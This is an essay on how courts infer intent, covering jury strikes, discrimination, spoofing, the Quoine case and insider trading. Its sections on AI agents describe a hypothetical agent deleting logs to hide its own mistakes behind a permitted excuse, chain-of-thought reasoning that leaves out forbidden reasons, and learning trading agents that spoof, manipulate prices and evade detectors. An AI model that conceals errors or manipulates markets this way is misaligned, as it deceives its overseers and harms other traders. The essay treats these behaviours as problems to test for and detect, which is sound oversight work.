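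The closest comparison involved Carolyn Wright, a Black woman who strongly favoured the death penalty and had a relative who worked as a prison guard. Evans said he struck her partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father. But Winona is small, and white jurors also knew many of the people involved. Wright had some connection to 34 people in the case, while among the white jurors Chesteen had connections to 31, Bobby Lester to 27 and Harold Waller to 18. The prosecution asked none of these three individually about their connections. It accepted Chesteen and Lester, who both worked at a bank and had dealt with Flowers's family there.

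Evans gave two further reasons for striking Wright. The furniture shop had sued her over a debt 13 years earlier, but she had paid it. He also said that she had worked with one of Flowers's sisters, which was untrue. He made inaccurate statements about three other Black jurors, including that one of them was Flowers's aunt.

The comparison with white jurors assumes that someone who acts on a reason will act on it wherever it applies. If Evans cared about connections to witnesses, he should have cared about Chesteen's. The Court overturned the conviction by seven votes to two, but it did not hold that the history, the strike count, the questioning or the comparison would have been enough alone. It conceded that the strike against Wright might have been acceptable in a different context. The Federal Docket's case summary, *Flowers v. Mississippi (U.S. Supreme Court, June 2019)*, quotes Justice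 Alito's view that the case was "likely one of a kind". He may well be right, since few defendants can point to several earlier trials by the same prosecutor.

### Written notes, and a judge who stopped too early

Timothy Foster, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia in 1987, had more direct evidence. Prosecutors had struck all four Black people left in the jury pool and given several reasons for each. Nearly twenty years later, his lawyers obtained the prosecution's file under the state's open records law. Someone had highlighted the Black prospective jurors' names in green on copies of the jury list, with a key marked to show that green "represents Blacks". A list headed "definite NO's" began with the five Black people who had originally qualified.

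One of them was Marilyn Garrett. A prosecutor had told the trial judge that he was unsure about her and decided to strike her only at the last minute, yet her name was on that list. He had also objected that she was divorced and, at 34, too young, but he had not struck three of the four divorced white jurors, and a white juror aged 21 had served. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the Supreme Court held, seven to one, that race had motivated the strikes against Garrett and another Black juror. Georgia argued that the prosecutors had recorded race only so that they could answer a *Batson* objection. The majority did not believe this, partly because the state had taken decades to offer this explanation.

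In 2026 the Court decided another Mississippi case prosecuted by Doug Evans, and the trial judge had presided over two of Flowers's trials (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court rules for Black death row inmate from Mississippi*, 2026). At Terry Pitchford's 2006 trial for capital murder, Evans struck four of the five Black prospective jurors. The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi man on death row* reports that he struck only three of the 36 white ones and had marked names on his list with a "W" or a "B".

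Evans said that one Black juror had returned to court 15 minutes late, that two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and that the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young unmarried father. The judge declared each reason race-neutral as he heard it and moved on. When the defence raised the objection again, he cut the lawyers off. In *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the judge had left out the third step, because he neither let the defence argue that the reasons were pretextual nor decided whether they were. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the defence had made only a statistical argument during jury selection and first compared the struck jurors with white ones after the trial, in a single sentence of a motion. He noted that one of Pitchford's lawyers later said she had failed to challenge the reasons as pretextual at trial.

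The majority did not decide what Evans's real reasons were, but it observed that comparing struck jurors with similar white jurors is often the only way to prove a violation at the third step. The trial judge had established that Evans could name a neutral reason for each strike, which almost any lawyer could do.

### Discrimination at work, and decisions with more than one reason

American employers can likewise dismiss most workers for almost any reason, but not because of their race or sex. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out a three-stage test for proving discrimination that resembles the later one in *Batson*. The company had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, and refused to rehire him after he joined a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. Green could meet the first stage by showing that he belonged to a racial minority,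 was qualified for an open job and was turned down, and that the company kept looking for someone. The company then had to state a lawful reason, and it named the protest. Green could still win by showing that this reason was a pretext, for example with evidence that the company had kept white workers who had done something comparably serious.

Showing that a stated reason is false doesn't establish the true one. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the reasons a halfway house gave for dismissing a Black supervisor, but thought a personal grudge might explain the dismissal. The Supreme Court held that a judge or jury who disbelieves the employer may find discrimination but does not have to. The inference from a false reason to discrimination is therefore permissive, like the inference from natural consequences to intent.

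A decision can also have a lawful and an unlawful reason at once. Ann Hopkins, a candidate for partnership at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, had won valuable contracts, but colleagues found her abrasive, which was a lawful reason to hesitate. A partner also advised her to walk and dress more femininely and to wear make-up and jewellery. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), four justices suggested that sex was a motivating reason if the employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of the decision, would have included sex in a truthful answer. They thought the firm could still escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. Congress changed this in 1991. An employer is now liable if race or sex was a motivating factor, and proving that it would have made the same decision only limits what the employee can recover.

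The Supreme Court asks whether race motivated a prosecutor's jury strike "in substantial part". In *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008), the Court left open whether a prosecutor can defend the strike by showing that he would have struck the juror anyway.

*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) concerned the first stage of the employment test. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, complained that a state agency had refused her a promotion and later demoted her, giving the jobs to a lesbian woman and a gay man. A federal appeals court held that because she belonged to a majority group, she needed additional evidence that the agency was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the first stage requires the same showing from everyone. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, questioned whether courts should keep the three-stage test,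 since judges had invented it and the statute contains nothing like it.

### The ease of inventing a neutral reason

Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a separate opinion in *Batson v. Kentucky*, predicted that the decision would not end racial discrimination in jury selection. He argued that any prosecutor can easily give a neutral reason and that judges are poorly equipped to second-guess it. He also thought a prosecutor might sincerely find a Black juror "sullen" or "distant" but not a white juror who behaved the same way. Such a prosecutor believes the reason he gives, so a judge who watches for signs of lying will miss the discrimination. Marshall wanted to abolish peremptory strikes, and Arizona did so in 2022.

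Evidence like that in *Flowers* can expose an invented reason, which is one reply to Marshall, but even in that case the justices disagreed about what the evidence proved. According to The Federal Docket's summary of his dissent, Thomas found no purposeful discrimination and thought *Batson* was wrongly decided. No two jurors differ only in race, so a judge inclined to accept the prosecutor's explanation can usually find some other difference between them.

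Washington State's Supreme Court took a different approach in General Rule 37, adopted in 2018. Under the rule, a judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer "could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it, even without finding that the lawyer discriminated on purpose. The rule defines this observer as someone who knows that unconscious bias has kept people off juries. It also presumes certain reasons invalid because lawyers have often used them to exclude minorities. These include distrusting the police, being close to someone with a conviction, and having a child outside marriage. The prosecutor gave reasons on that list for three of the four strikes at Pitchford's trial.

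General Rule 37 sets an objective standard, so the judge no longer has to find out what the lawyer was thinking. As a result, a lawyer with an innocent reason may lose a strike. Washington can accept this error because it does little harm. One more qualified person serves on the jury, and nobody is punished. But under the same standard in employment law, a company might have to pay damages for a reason it never had.

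### Rerunning an agent with one feature changed

The justices could not find out what Evans would have done with a white juror who was otherwise exactly like Carolyn Wright. They had to compare Wright with Pamela Chesteen, who differed from her in more than race. An engineer can often test an AI agent more directly, by changing only one detail of a case and seeing whether the agent's decision changes.

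An engineer can test whether the mistake recorded in the expired log affected the agent's choice to delete it in the earlier example. She restores everything the agent had available before the deletion, including its instructions, the files and the record of its earlier steps. She then removes the mistake from the log and runs the agent again. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so she runs each version many times. With 1,000 runs of each, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about five percentage points between the deletion rates. If the agent deletes the log in 90 per cent of runs with the mistake and 40 per cent without it, her change to the log almost certainly affected its choice.

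She can also change the expiry date, which gives four versions of the log. The table shows how four simplified agents would treat them.

| Version of the log | Follows the retention rule | Hides its mistakes | Hides mistakes only when it has an excuse | Deletes on either ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired, records a mistake | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Expired, no mistake | Deletes | Keeps | Keeps | Deletes |
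| Not expired, records a mistake | Keeps | Deletes | Keeps | Deletes |
| Not expired, no mistake | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |

All four agents delete the original log, and all four could truthfully explain that it had expired. The agent that hides mistakes only when it has an excuse is like a prosecutor who strikes Black jurors whenever he can cite another reason. The agent never breaks the retention rule, but it keeps expired logs that contain no mistake, while an agent simply applying the rule would delete them.

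The agent that deletes on either ground is harder to judge. If the engineer removes only the mistake, the agent still deletes the log because it has expired. If she changes only the date, the agent still deletes it because of the mistake. Changing one feature at a time therefore suggests that neither mattered. The four justices in *Price Waterhouse* anticipated this difficulty with an example of two forces pushing an object, either of which would have moved it alone. Together, the four versions show that the agent responds to both considerations, but not which of them it acted on in the original run.

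Anyone writing a requirement for the agent faces the choice Congress faced in 1991. They can require that the mistake not change the outcome, which is like the "same decision" defence. An engineer can test this by rerunning the agent, for whatever situations they try. Or they can require that the mistake play no part in the decision, which is stricter and may take evidence about the agent's internal processing as well as its choices to check.

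Features that go together cause a different problem. Removing the mistake also shortens the log and removes words such as "error", and the agent may have been responding to the length or the words. The engineer can substitute another program's mistake of the same length, which rules out some rival explanations but not all. The problem is worse for a feature like race. If an agent screens job applicants, she can change the name on an application, but the agent may still infer race from a postcode or a school. She then has to decide which of those features count as part of race for the test. Washington's list of suspect reasons is one way to make that decision in advance.

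The questioning in *Flowers* suggests that where the rerun begins also matters. Suppose the agent first searches for logs that record its own mistakes and then checks the expiry dates of those logs only. It then has a valid reason under the retention rule for every deletion. If the engineer reruns only the last step with the mistake removed, the agent will still delete the log and will look innocent. She has to start the rerun before the search. She can also count how many logs of each kind the agent opened, much as the Court counted questions to Black and white jurors.

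An agent's chain of thought may serve as its neutral explanation. A reviewer who approves an action because the chain of thought gives a permitted reason has stopped where Pitchford's trial judge did. The notes in Foster's case were convincing because the prosecutors wrote them before the strikes and probably never expected the defence to read them. A chain of thought also comes before the action, but if a developer has penalised an agent for writing down forbidden reasons, the agent may have learned to leave them out while still acting on them.

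A rerun also doesn't show how the agent came to respond to its mistakes. The deployer may have told it to keep error counts low, which the engineer can check by removing that instruction and running the agent again. If the tendency came from training, she would need other evidence, such as the developer's records, to find out whether anyone at the developer wanted it.

If nobody can rerun the agent, perhaps because the provider has withdrawn the model or nobody saved the files, a deployer could use a rule like Washington's and block any deletion in which an outside observer could see the agent's own mistake as a factor. Needlessly blocking the deletion of old logs would waste little more than storage space, but needlessly blocking the shutdown of a failing machine could do more damage than occasionally letting the agent act for a bad reason.

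## Spoofing and the intent written into a trading program

Spoofing is a form of market manipulation that the law defines by intent. American prosecutors have used the code of trading programs, and the testimony of people who wrote it, to prove that intent. A trader who automates a strategy has to decide in advance what the program will do in situations that may never arise, and the code records those decisions. In Curtis Flowers's appeal, by contrast, the justices had to infer the prosecutor's reasons from the jury strikes he made.

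### Orders that a trader means to cancel

Traders on an exchange can usually cancel an order until someone accepts it, and they often do so lawfully as prices change. But in 2010 Congress banned spoofing on futures exchanges, defining it as placing a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone trades against it (7 U.S.C. 6c(a)(5)(C)). The ban also covers conduct that has the character of spoofing or is "commonly known to the trade" by that name. The offence therefore depends on what the trader intends when placing the order.

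Recklessness is not enough to prove spoofing. A neighbouring clause of the statute covers "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading at the close of the day, but Congress left the word "reckless" out of the spoofing clause. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the statute, and even in a civil case it has to prove something beyond recklessness, according to *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a guide by the law firm King & Spalding.

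An invented example shows how spoofing makes money. Oil futures trade in contracts of 1,000 barrels. The highest bid is $70.00 a barrel and the lowest offer is $70.03. A trader wants ten contracts for less than $70.03, so she bids $70.01 for them. She then offers to sell 400 contracts, half at $70.03 and half at $70.04.

| Price | Contracts wanted, before | Contracts for sale, before | Contracts wanted, after | Contracts for sale, after |
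|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70.04 | – | 30 | – | 230 |
| $70.03 | – | 20 | – | 220 |
| $70.01 | – | – | 10 | – |
| $70.00 | 20 | – | 20 | – |
| $69.99 | 30 | – | 30 | – |

Buyers and sellers were evenly matched at 50 contracts each, but now 450 contracts are for sale and buyers want only 60. Other traders' programs treat this as a sign that the price is about to fall, and one of them sells her ten contracts at $70.01 before it does. She then cancels her order to sell 400. Next she does the same thing in reverse, offering her ten contracts at $70.02 with large bids below that price, and makes a cent a barrel, or $100. The large orders are dangerous to her because if someone had bought all 400 contracts, she would have had to deliver oil worth about $28 million.

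An oil producer might place the same 400 sell orders intending to sell, then cancel them a moment later after learning that a pipeline had failed. The exchange would record the same orders and cancellations, but the producer would have committed no offence.

### The programs Michael Coscia ordered

In 2011 a trader named Michael Coscia ran two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, for about ten weeks. In one sequence, the software offered five copper contracts at slightly above the market price and placed large buy orders at rising prices until someone bought the five. It then bid for five contracts at a lower price, placed sell orders for 184, bought the five and cancelled its other orders. The whole sequence took about two-thirds of a second. The programs repeated the cycle tens of thousands of times and earned him $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and fraud, and the judge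 sentenced him to three years in prison. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions.

Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone could have traded against them, and some people did. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98 per cent of their orders, and he saw no tangible difference between his intent and theirs. The judges replied that a lawful trader cancels because of something that happens after the order is placed, whereas a spoofer never intends the order to be filled.

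The best evidence of this came from Jeremiah Park, who had designed the programs. He testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park had built them to cancel the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), when someone filled part of a large order, or when the small order went through.

Together, these three rules leave no situation in which the program waits for a large order to be filled, and an investigator can see this from the design without watching any trades. Each rule would be unremarkable alone. Many honest orders expire after a set time, and cancelling on a partial fill is a response to a later event, which is how the judges described lawful trading. When lawyers asked Coscia in a deposition why the program protected only the large orders from being filled, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

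The trading records supported Park's account.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

Cancellation alone is very weak evidence of spoofing. If ordinary high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders and Coscia cancelled nearly all of his large ones, a single cancellation raises the odds of spoofing by only about 2 per cent. The difference between his cancellation rates for large and small orders is much stronger evidence. Like the comparison between Black and white jurors in *Flowers*, it tests the innocent explanation, since a trader reacting to a market move should have cancelled orders of both sizes. A compliance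 director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that Coscia was the only trader he had looked at in that period whose large and small orders had completely different cancellation rates. The judges found that all the evidence together could easily prove spoofing, and that no single piece had to.

An exchange could avoid the question of intent by requiring large orders to stay open for at least a second. According to figures from the trial, more than 99 per cent of Coscia's large orders would have broken that rule, as would about 35 per cent of those from other high-frequency traders.

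### A programmer whose customer was the spoofer

Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote custom software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who used it to spoof the market in futures on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. The US Department of Justice's case page, *Jitesh Thakkar*, describes charges of conspiracy and of spoofing on two dates in 2013. The law firm Perkins Coie (2019) noted during the trial that the department had previously brought spoofing cases only against traders.

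Partway through the trial, Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because prosecutors had presented no evidence from which jurors could find one, according to Steptoe's *Law360 Quotes Stacie Hartman on Spoofing Prosecutions*. The jury still had to decide whether he had aided Sarao's spoofing, which depended on whether he knew how Sarao would use the software. *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (Eby and Trombino, 2019) reports that the jurors deliberated for more than a day without agreeing, with ten of the twelve reportedly in favour of acquittal. The government then decided not to try him again, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

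The CFTC had also sued Thakkar and his company. In September 2019 the judge in that case turned down their request for an early ruling in their favour, calling it premature (FinanceFeeds, *Software developer accused of aiding spoofing scheme fails to secure summary judgment*, 2019).

Coscia had ordered the programs, run them and kept the profits, so jurors could infer his intent directly from Park's description of what he had asked for. Thakkar was the programmer, so jurors had to consider what he knew of his customer's purpose. A program's code may make its user's plan obvious without proving that the author knew of the plan, particularly if some of its functions also have honest uses. Developers of AI agents are usually closer to Thakkar's position than to Coscia's, because they sell one system to many customers and know little about what each one wants it for.

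### Quoine and the ten-bitcoin price

A civil dispute in Singapore raised the question of what a firm knows when its software makes a contract by itself. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 per cent of the market-making there, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update its quoting program. The program stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and over six days the existing orders ran down.

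The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and began buying ether for them at the best price available. The remaining sellers included B2C2, a trading firm whose program had priced ether at about ten bitcoin each, when the market rate was around 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for more than 3,000 bitcoin in thirteen trades. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

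Quoine's main defence was that the customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A court can also set the contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided by four to one that B2C2's knowledge was the knowledge of its programmer, Maxime Boonen. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon's judgment relied on the software being deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The program could do only what Boonen had written, so the judges inferred what he had been thinking from its output. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was acting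 to take advantage of that. He needed to have had in mind only that type of mistake, not the specific one, which was a forgotten update.

In the majority's view, a programmer's knowledge also matters throughout the period from the writing of the code to the moment of the contract. Someone who writes an innocent program, then discovers that other traders are making mistakes and leaves it running to profit from them, cannot rely on his earlier innocence.

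Boonen explained that his software needed at least one price to work from and would have stopped if the order book were empty, so he gave it an artificial one. He first chose "a very high number", then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and later to ten. The trial judge accepted that Boonen never thought there was a real possibility that anyone would pay the price, and called his programming opportunistic but not sinister. Asia Law Network, a legal education site, cites an email Boonen sent with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which someone who had set a trap would have had little reason to send. B2C2 won on the contract claim.

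Lord Mance, an English judge sitting on the court, dissented. According to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), he wanted to adapt the rules on mistake to computerised trading. Under his approach, a court could set a contract aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person. A price 250 times the market rate easily meets that test, whatever Boonen had in mind when he typed it. The Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts* contrasts this approach with the majority's focus on what the programmer contemplated.

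The majority had rejected a similar argument from Quoine about what the traders would have agreed if they had met on the floor of an exchange. The judges found this artificial because both sides had chosen to let their programs trade without a final human check. Their objection has some force, since firms that trade this way want to know that a completed trade will stand. But Lord Mance's objective standard has the advantage that a court could apply it to software whose prices nobody wrote, though the majority did not need that in this case. Kingsley Napley, a London law firm, observed after the trial that the dispute might have been much harder to resolve if the computer had set its own price limits.

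### An agent told only to make a profit

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) investigated whether a trading agent would learn to spoof if nobody asked it to. He placed the agent in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. A thousand of them traded on private estimates of the stock's value. The other ten were fast traders that predicted short-term price changes from the order book, so false orders could distort their predictions.

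Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and checked that it made money. He then trained a neural network to tell the program's orders from those of honest traders. The network scores a trader's last twenty actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). It made very few errors on simulated data.

Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with an agent that used Q-learning. A Q-learning agent estimates the long-term reward from each action in each situation, updates these estimates with experience, and comes to favour the actions with the highest estimates. The reward was the profit or loss from each completed trade, minus a small fee for every message to the exchange. One version could only buy at the going price, sell or do nothing, so it could not spoof. It earned about $405 a day. Another version could also place bids slightly below the market price, move them when the price changed and cancel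 them. It earned $61,764 a day in Byrd's main comparison, with an average detector score of 0.755. A fixed set of spoofing rules that he had written scored 0.842.

Nobody told this agent to place decoys, but Byrd had given it the actions it needed to do so. He had fixed the size of the lower bids, and one of the available actions cancelled them and placed new ones near the latest price. The agent had to learn when to use these actions. An agent that also had to invent them might take much longer to discover spoofing, or never discover it.

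Byrd tried two countermeasures. The first, reward shaping, reduces the reward for a profitable trade according to the detector's score:

adjusted reward = reward × (1 − score)

A profit of $1,000 on a sequence that scores 0.75 therefore counts as $250. The second, action reranking, adds each possible action to the agent's recent history, scores the result, and makes the agent less likely to choose actions that look like spoofing.

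| Trader | Detector score | Profit per day | Result for the fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learner that cannot cancel | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the last two agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the final column gives reason to doubt this. The fast traders, the natural victims of spoofing, lost about fifty times as much to these agents as to the honest rules. Perhaps the agents found a lawful strategy that the honest rules lacked, or they may have gone on misleading the fast traders with sequences that the detector had not learned to recognise. The agents' low scores can't show which explanation is right, because training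 pushed them towards low scores. Byrd equates spoofing with a high score, and acknowledges that his method can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises.

Wang and Wellman (2020) trained a spoofing agent against a detector that kept improving. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that the spoofing could be adapted to evade the detectors but became less effective in the process. A detector may therefore limit the damage from spoofing even if it doesn't stop it.

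### Whose intent to cancel?

Suppose a firm deploys Byrd's unrestricted agent in a real futures market and instructs it only to make a profit. No one could testify, as Park did, that someone asked for a decoy, and an honest trader could use the same reward function as a spoofer. Byrd points to CFTC guidance that reckless trading is not spoofing, and infers that an agent's inadvertent spoofing may not currently be a violation. An agent's conduct also goes beyond its instructions when it breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack.

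The Singapore majority's longer time frame would narrow the gap. If the firm's engineers see in testing that the agent places bids only to withdraw them, and deploy it anyway, their test reports could serve as evidence in the way Park's testimony did, because they show that the engineers knew what the agent's orders were for. But a firm can avoid this knowledge by never examining the pattern of cancellations, so it has an incentive not to look. Byrd suggests that regulators could require firms to run spoofing detectors, which would remove some of that incentive.

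Spoofing is only one kind of manipulation that a learning agent might find. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning, to study when spoofing pays. They gave their agent the manipulative actions ready-made. In later work by Shearer and colleagues (2023), which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also describes, an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) extends this research to an agent that can have a language model write social media posts. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) concludes from the research on spoofing that trading agents often adopt it and disrupt markets when they do, though the experiments it cites were simulations.

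*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies an agent that never cancels an order. In its simulated market, a purchase of v units permanently raises the price by θv^δ, where θ is a constant and δ is 0.1. Halving a purchase therefore reduces its effect on the price by only about 7 per cent, while a separate, temporary cost of trading falls to a quarter. A trader can push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything at the higher price. After 500 practice rounds, the agent learned to buy for twenty steps and sell at the twenty-first.

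The result needs two qualifications. The agent made a reliable profit at a middle level of volatility, but not at the level the researchers had estimated from Microsoft's share price. At that level, even the best strategy they could compute made no statistically significant profit. Their reward formula also favours buying at each step, and when they reversed its sign, the agent's trades went the other way. The strategy still matters for anyone drafting a rule. Because the agent means every order to go through, the definition of spoofing doesn't cover the strategy, and taking away the agent's power to cancel orders would not prevent it.

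Without a design document, an investigator can still examine what the agent learned. Byrd's agent distinguishes only a handful of situations, such as whether it holds stock and whether it has unfilled orders, so the investigator could list its preferred action in each. If the agent keeps moving its lower bids to prices where they are unlikely to be filled while it holds stock, and cancels them as soon as it has sold, the list would show much the same thing as Park's three cancellation rules. Such a list is impractical for an agent with a large neural network, so the investigator would have to run the agent in many market conditions and record what happens to its orders.

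That would establish a plan to cancel in the sense of a settled pattern. To find out why the agent has the pattern, Byrd could remove the ten fast traders from the simulation and train a new agent. If the new agent did not learn to place bids and then withdraw them, the first agent must have learned to do so because fooling those traders was profitable. Rerunning the first agent without them would not show this, because that agent can't tell whether anyone is reading its orders and might place them out of habit. The retraining would not show that the first agent predicted anyone's reaction when it placed a bid, because a Q-learning agent of this kind stores a single number for each action in each situation, with no separate forecast of what other traders will do.

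## Insider trading and the move from reasons to awareness

In a typical case of insider trading, a director or employee buys or sells their company's shares using important information that the public doesn't have. American judges, like the legislators who banned spoofing, described the offence in terms of the trader's reasons. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, replaced most of the inquiry into those reasons with an easier one into what the trader knew.

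The offence of insider trading comes from section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which forbids deception in connection with buying or selling securities but does not mention inside information. In 1997 the Supreme Court described it as trading "on the basis of" material, nonpublic information. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Judges disagreed about whether "on the basis of" meant that the information had to influence the trade or only that the trader had to possess it.

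### Using inside information or only having it

Harvey Pegram was a founder and director of Comptronix, an electronics manufacturer. On 14 September 1989 he attended a board meeting. According to the revised minutes, which he disputed, the chief executive warned that the company's largest customer was about to cut or end its orders and that the share price would probably fall. Pegram sold 20,000 shares between 19 and 26 September. On 6 October the company announced the loss of orders, and the share price fell from $3.63 to $2.63 in two trading days. The SEC calculated that he had avoided a loss of $17,625.

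Pegram said he had sold the shares to buy an eighteen-wheel truck for his son's business. He had discussed the sale with his stockbroker on 1 September, and the company's lawyer had approved a sale in August. An agreement with the underwriters had prevented him from selling earlier. He also kept almost 98 per cent of his shares. The SEC argued that none of this mattered, because he had the information when he sold.

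In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument. The statute is aimed at fraud, and the judges did not think every insider who trades while holding inside information commits fraud, so they required proof that the insider used the information. But they accepted that a trader's motives are hard for anyone else to prove, so they held that trading while holding inside information raises a "strong inference" of use. The insider can rebut this with evidence of another reason for the trade, and the jury weighs all the evidence.

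Pegram's evidence of an earlier plan was strong, but the judges still sent the case to a jury. Even if he had a genuine reason to sell, he might have used the news to decide when to sell or what price to accept. A test of an AI agent can miss this kind of influence if it records only whether the agent acted, and not when or on what scale.

The case also covered trades in 1992, for which the SEC had to prove even that Pegram had inside information. He had left the company by then. Pegram spoke by phone for 72 seconds with Richard Adler, a director, whom he had called the morning after Adler learned of a suspected accounting fraud there. Two minutes after placing that call, Pegram called his wife, and at about 8:07 she called their broker to sell 50,000 shares. The Pegrams had been planning since the summer to sell 150,000. Pegram said the first call was about electronic parts and the second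 was to wake his wife. The Eleventh Circuit held that a jury could reasonably infer from the timing that Adler had told Pegram about the fraud, and then that Pegram had used the information.

Richard Smith, a vice-president at a software company called PDA Engineering, left more direct evidence. In June 1993 he sold all his shares, then left a colleague a voicemail saying he was going to sell short "because I know its going to go down". Selling short means selling shares one doesn't own in the hope of buying them back for less. Another employee guessed the colleague's password, recorded the message and gave a copy to a co-worker, who alerted prosecutors. The trial judge excluded the recording because the employee had made it illegally, but the jury convicted Smith on the other evidence.

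In *United States v. Smith* (1998), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction and agreed that the government must prove use. The judges thought they could not adopt the inference from *Adler* because this was a criminal case. They cited *Sandstrom v. Montana*, in which the Supreme Court had rejected an instruction that let jurors presume intent. They also approved the trial judge's instruction that the information had to be a significant factor in Smith's decision but did not have to be the only one. The judges thought prosecutors could prove use without a confession. They gave the example of a first-time investor who receives inside information and the next day spends a large sum on options that will pay off only if the share price rises sharply.

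The Second Circuit had leaned the other way in *United States v. Teicher* (1993), though it did not have to decide the question. It thought that inside information, unlike a loaded weapon, "can not lay idle in the human brain". The Ninth Circuit replied that an insider who doesn't use the information has no advantage over anyone else. That is true, but it assumes that people can keep an important fact from influencing a relevant decision. Pegram himself may not have known whether the board meeting affected his timing.

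### Awareness as a substitute for use

The Eleventh Circuit noted that the SEC could adopt the possession test by rule if use turned out to be too hard to prove. The SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1 two years later. The SEC's 2022 release, *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures*, says that federal appeals courts had disagreed about what connection the law required between the information and the trade.

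The current rule appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as *Trading "on the basis of" material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*. A trade is now "on the basis of" inside information if the trader was aware of the information when making it. The SEC kept the old phrase but no longer requires the causal connection it suggests, so a court can find that someone traded on the basis of a fact without finding that the fact influenced them.

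The rule excuses people who committed to a trade before they became aware of the information. They must show that they had made a binding contract, instructed someone else to trade or adopted a written plan. The arrangement must fix the amount, price and date, set them by a written formula or computer program, or leave the person no later influence over the trades. Under the eCFR text, changing the amount, price or timing counts as ending the old plan and adopting a new one.

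Some insiders appear to have used this defence to trade on inside information, and in 2022 the SEC added conditions because of that concern. Directors and officers must now wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first trade, and most other people must wait 30. Directors and officers must also certify in a written plan that they are not aware of any inside information. Both changes make a plan better evidence that the decision to trade came before the inside information.

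Pegram's plan to buy a truck would not have been a defense under the present rule, because he only told his broker that he intended to sell. He did not make a contract, give an instruction or adopt a written plan. Even with a written plan dated 1 September, he would have had to wait until the end of November to sell. If he really did sell only to buy the truck, the rule would make him liable even though the inside information was not his reason for selling. The SEC accepts that result in return for a test that is easier to apply.

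The awareness test also applies only to purchases and sales, so it misses an insider who is about to sell but keeps the shares because of favorable inside information. The test does not remove every difficulty of proof either, since the SEC would still have to establish what Pegram learned in a 72-second telephone call.

Lawyers still disagree about whether insider trading requires using inside information or only possessing it. Jacobs and Dillon (2023), writing for practitioners, give the example of an executive who learns of an accounting error that will force her company to correct its published earnings, and decides to sell her shares anyway. They say her liability depends partly on whether possession is enough. Nelson (2025) finds that appeals courts still interpret the mental element differently. He wants the Supreme Court to hold that possession creates a rebuttable presumption of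 use, which is close to what the Eleventh Circuit decided in 1998.

### Keeping the information from whoever decides

A bank may have one department that advises on mergers and another that trades shares. If the bank counted as aware of whatever any employee knew, its traders could hardly trade. Under Rule 10b5-1, a firm has a defence if the individual who made the investment decision was not aware of the inside information and the firm had reasonable procedures to prevent insider trading. These can include information barriers, which stop the advisers' knowledge from reaching the traders.

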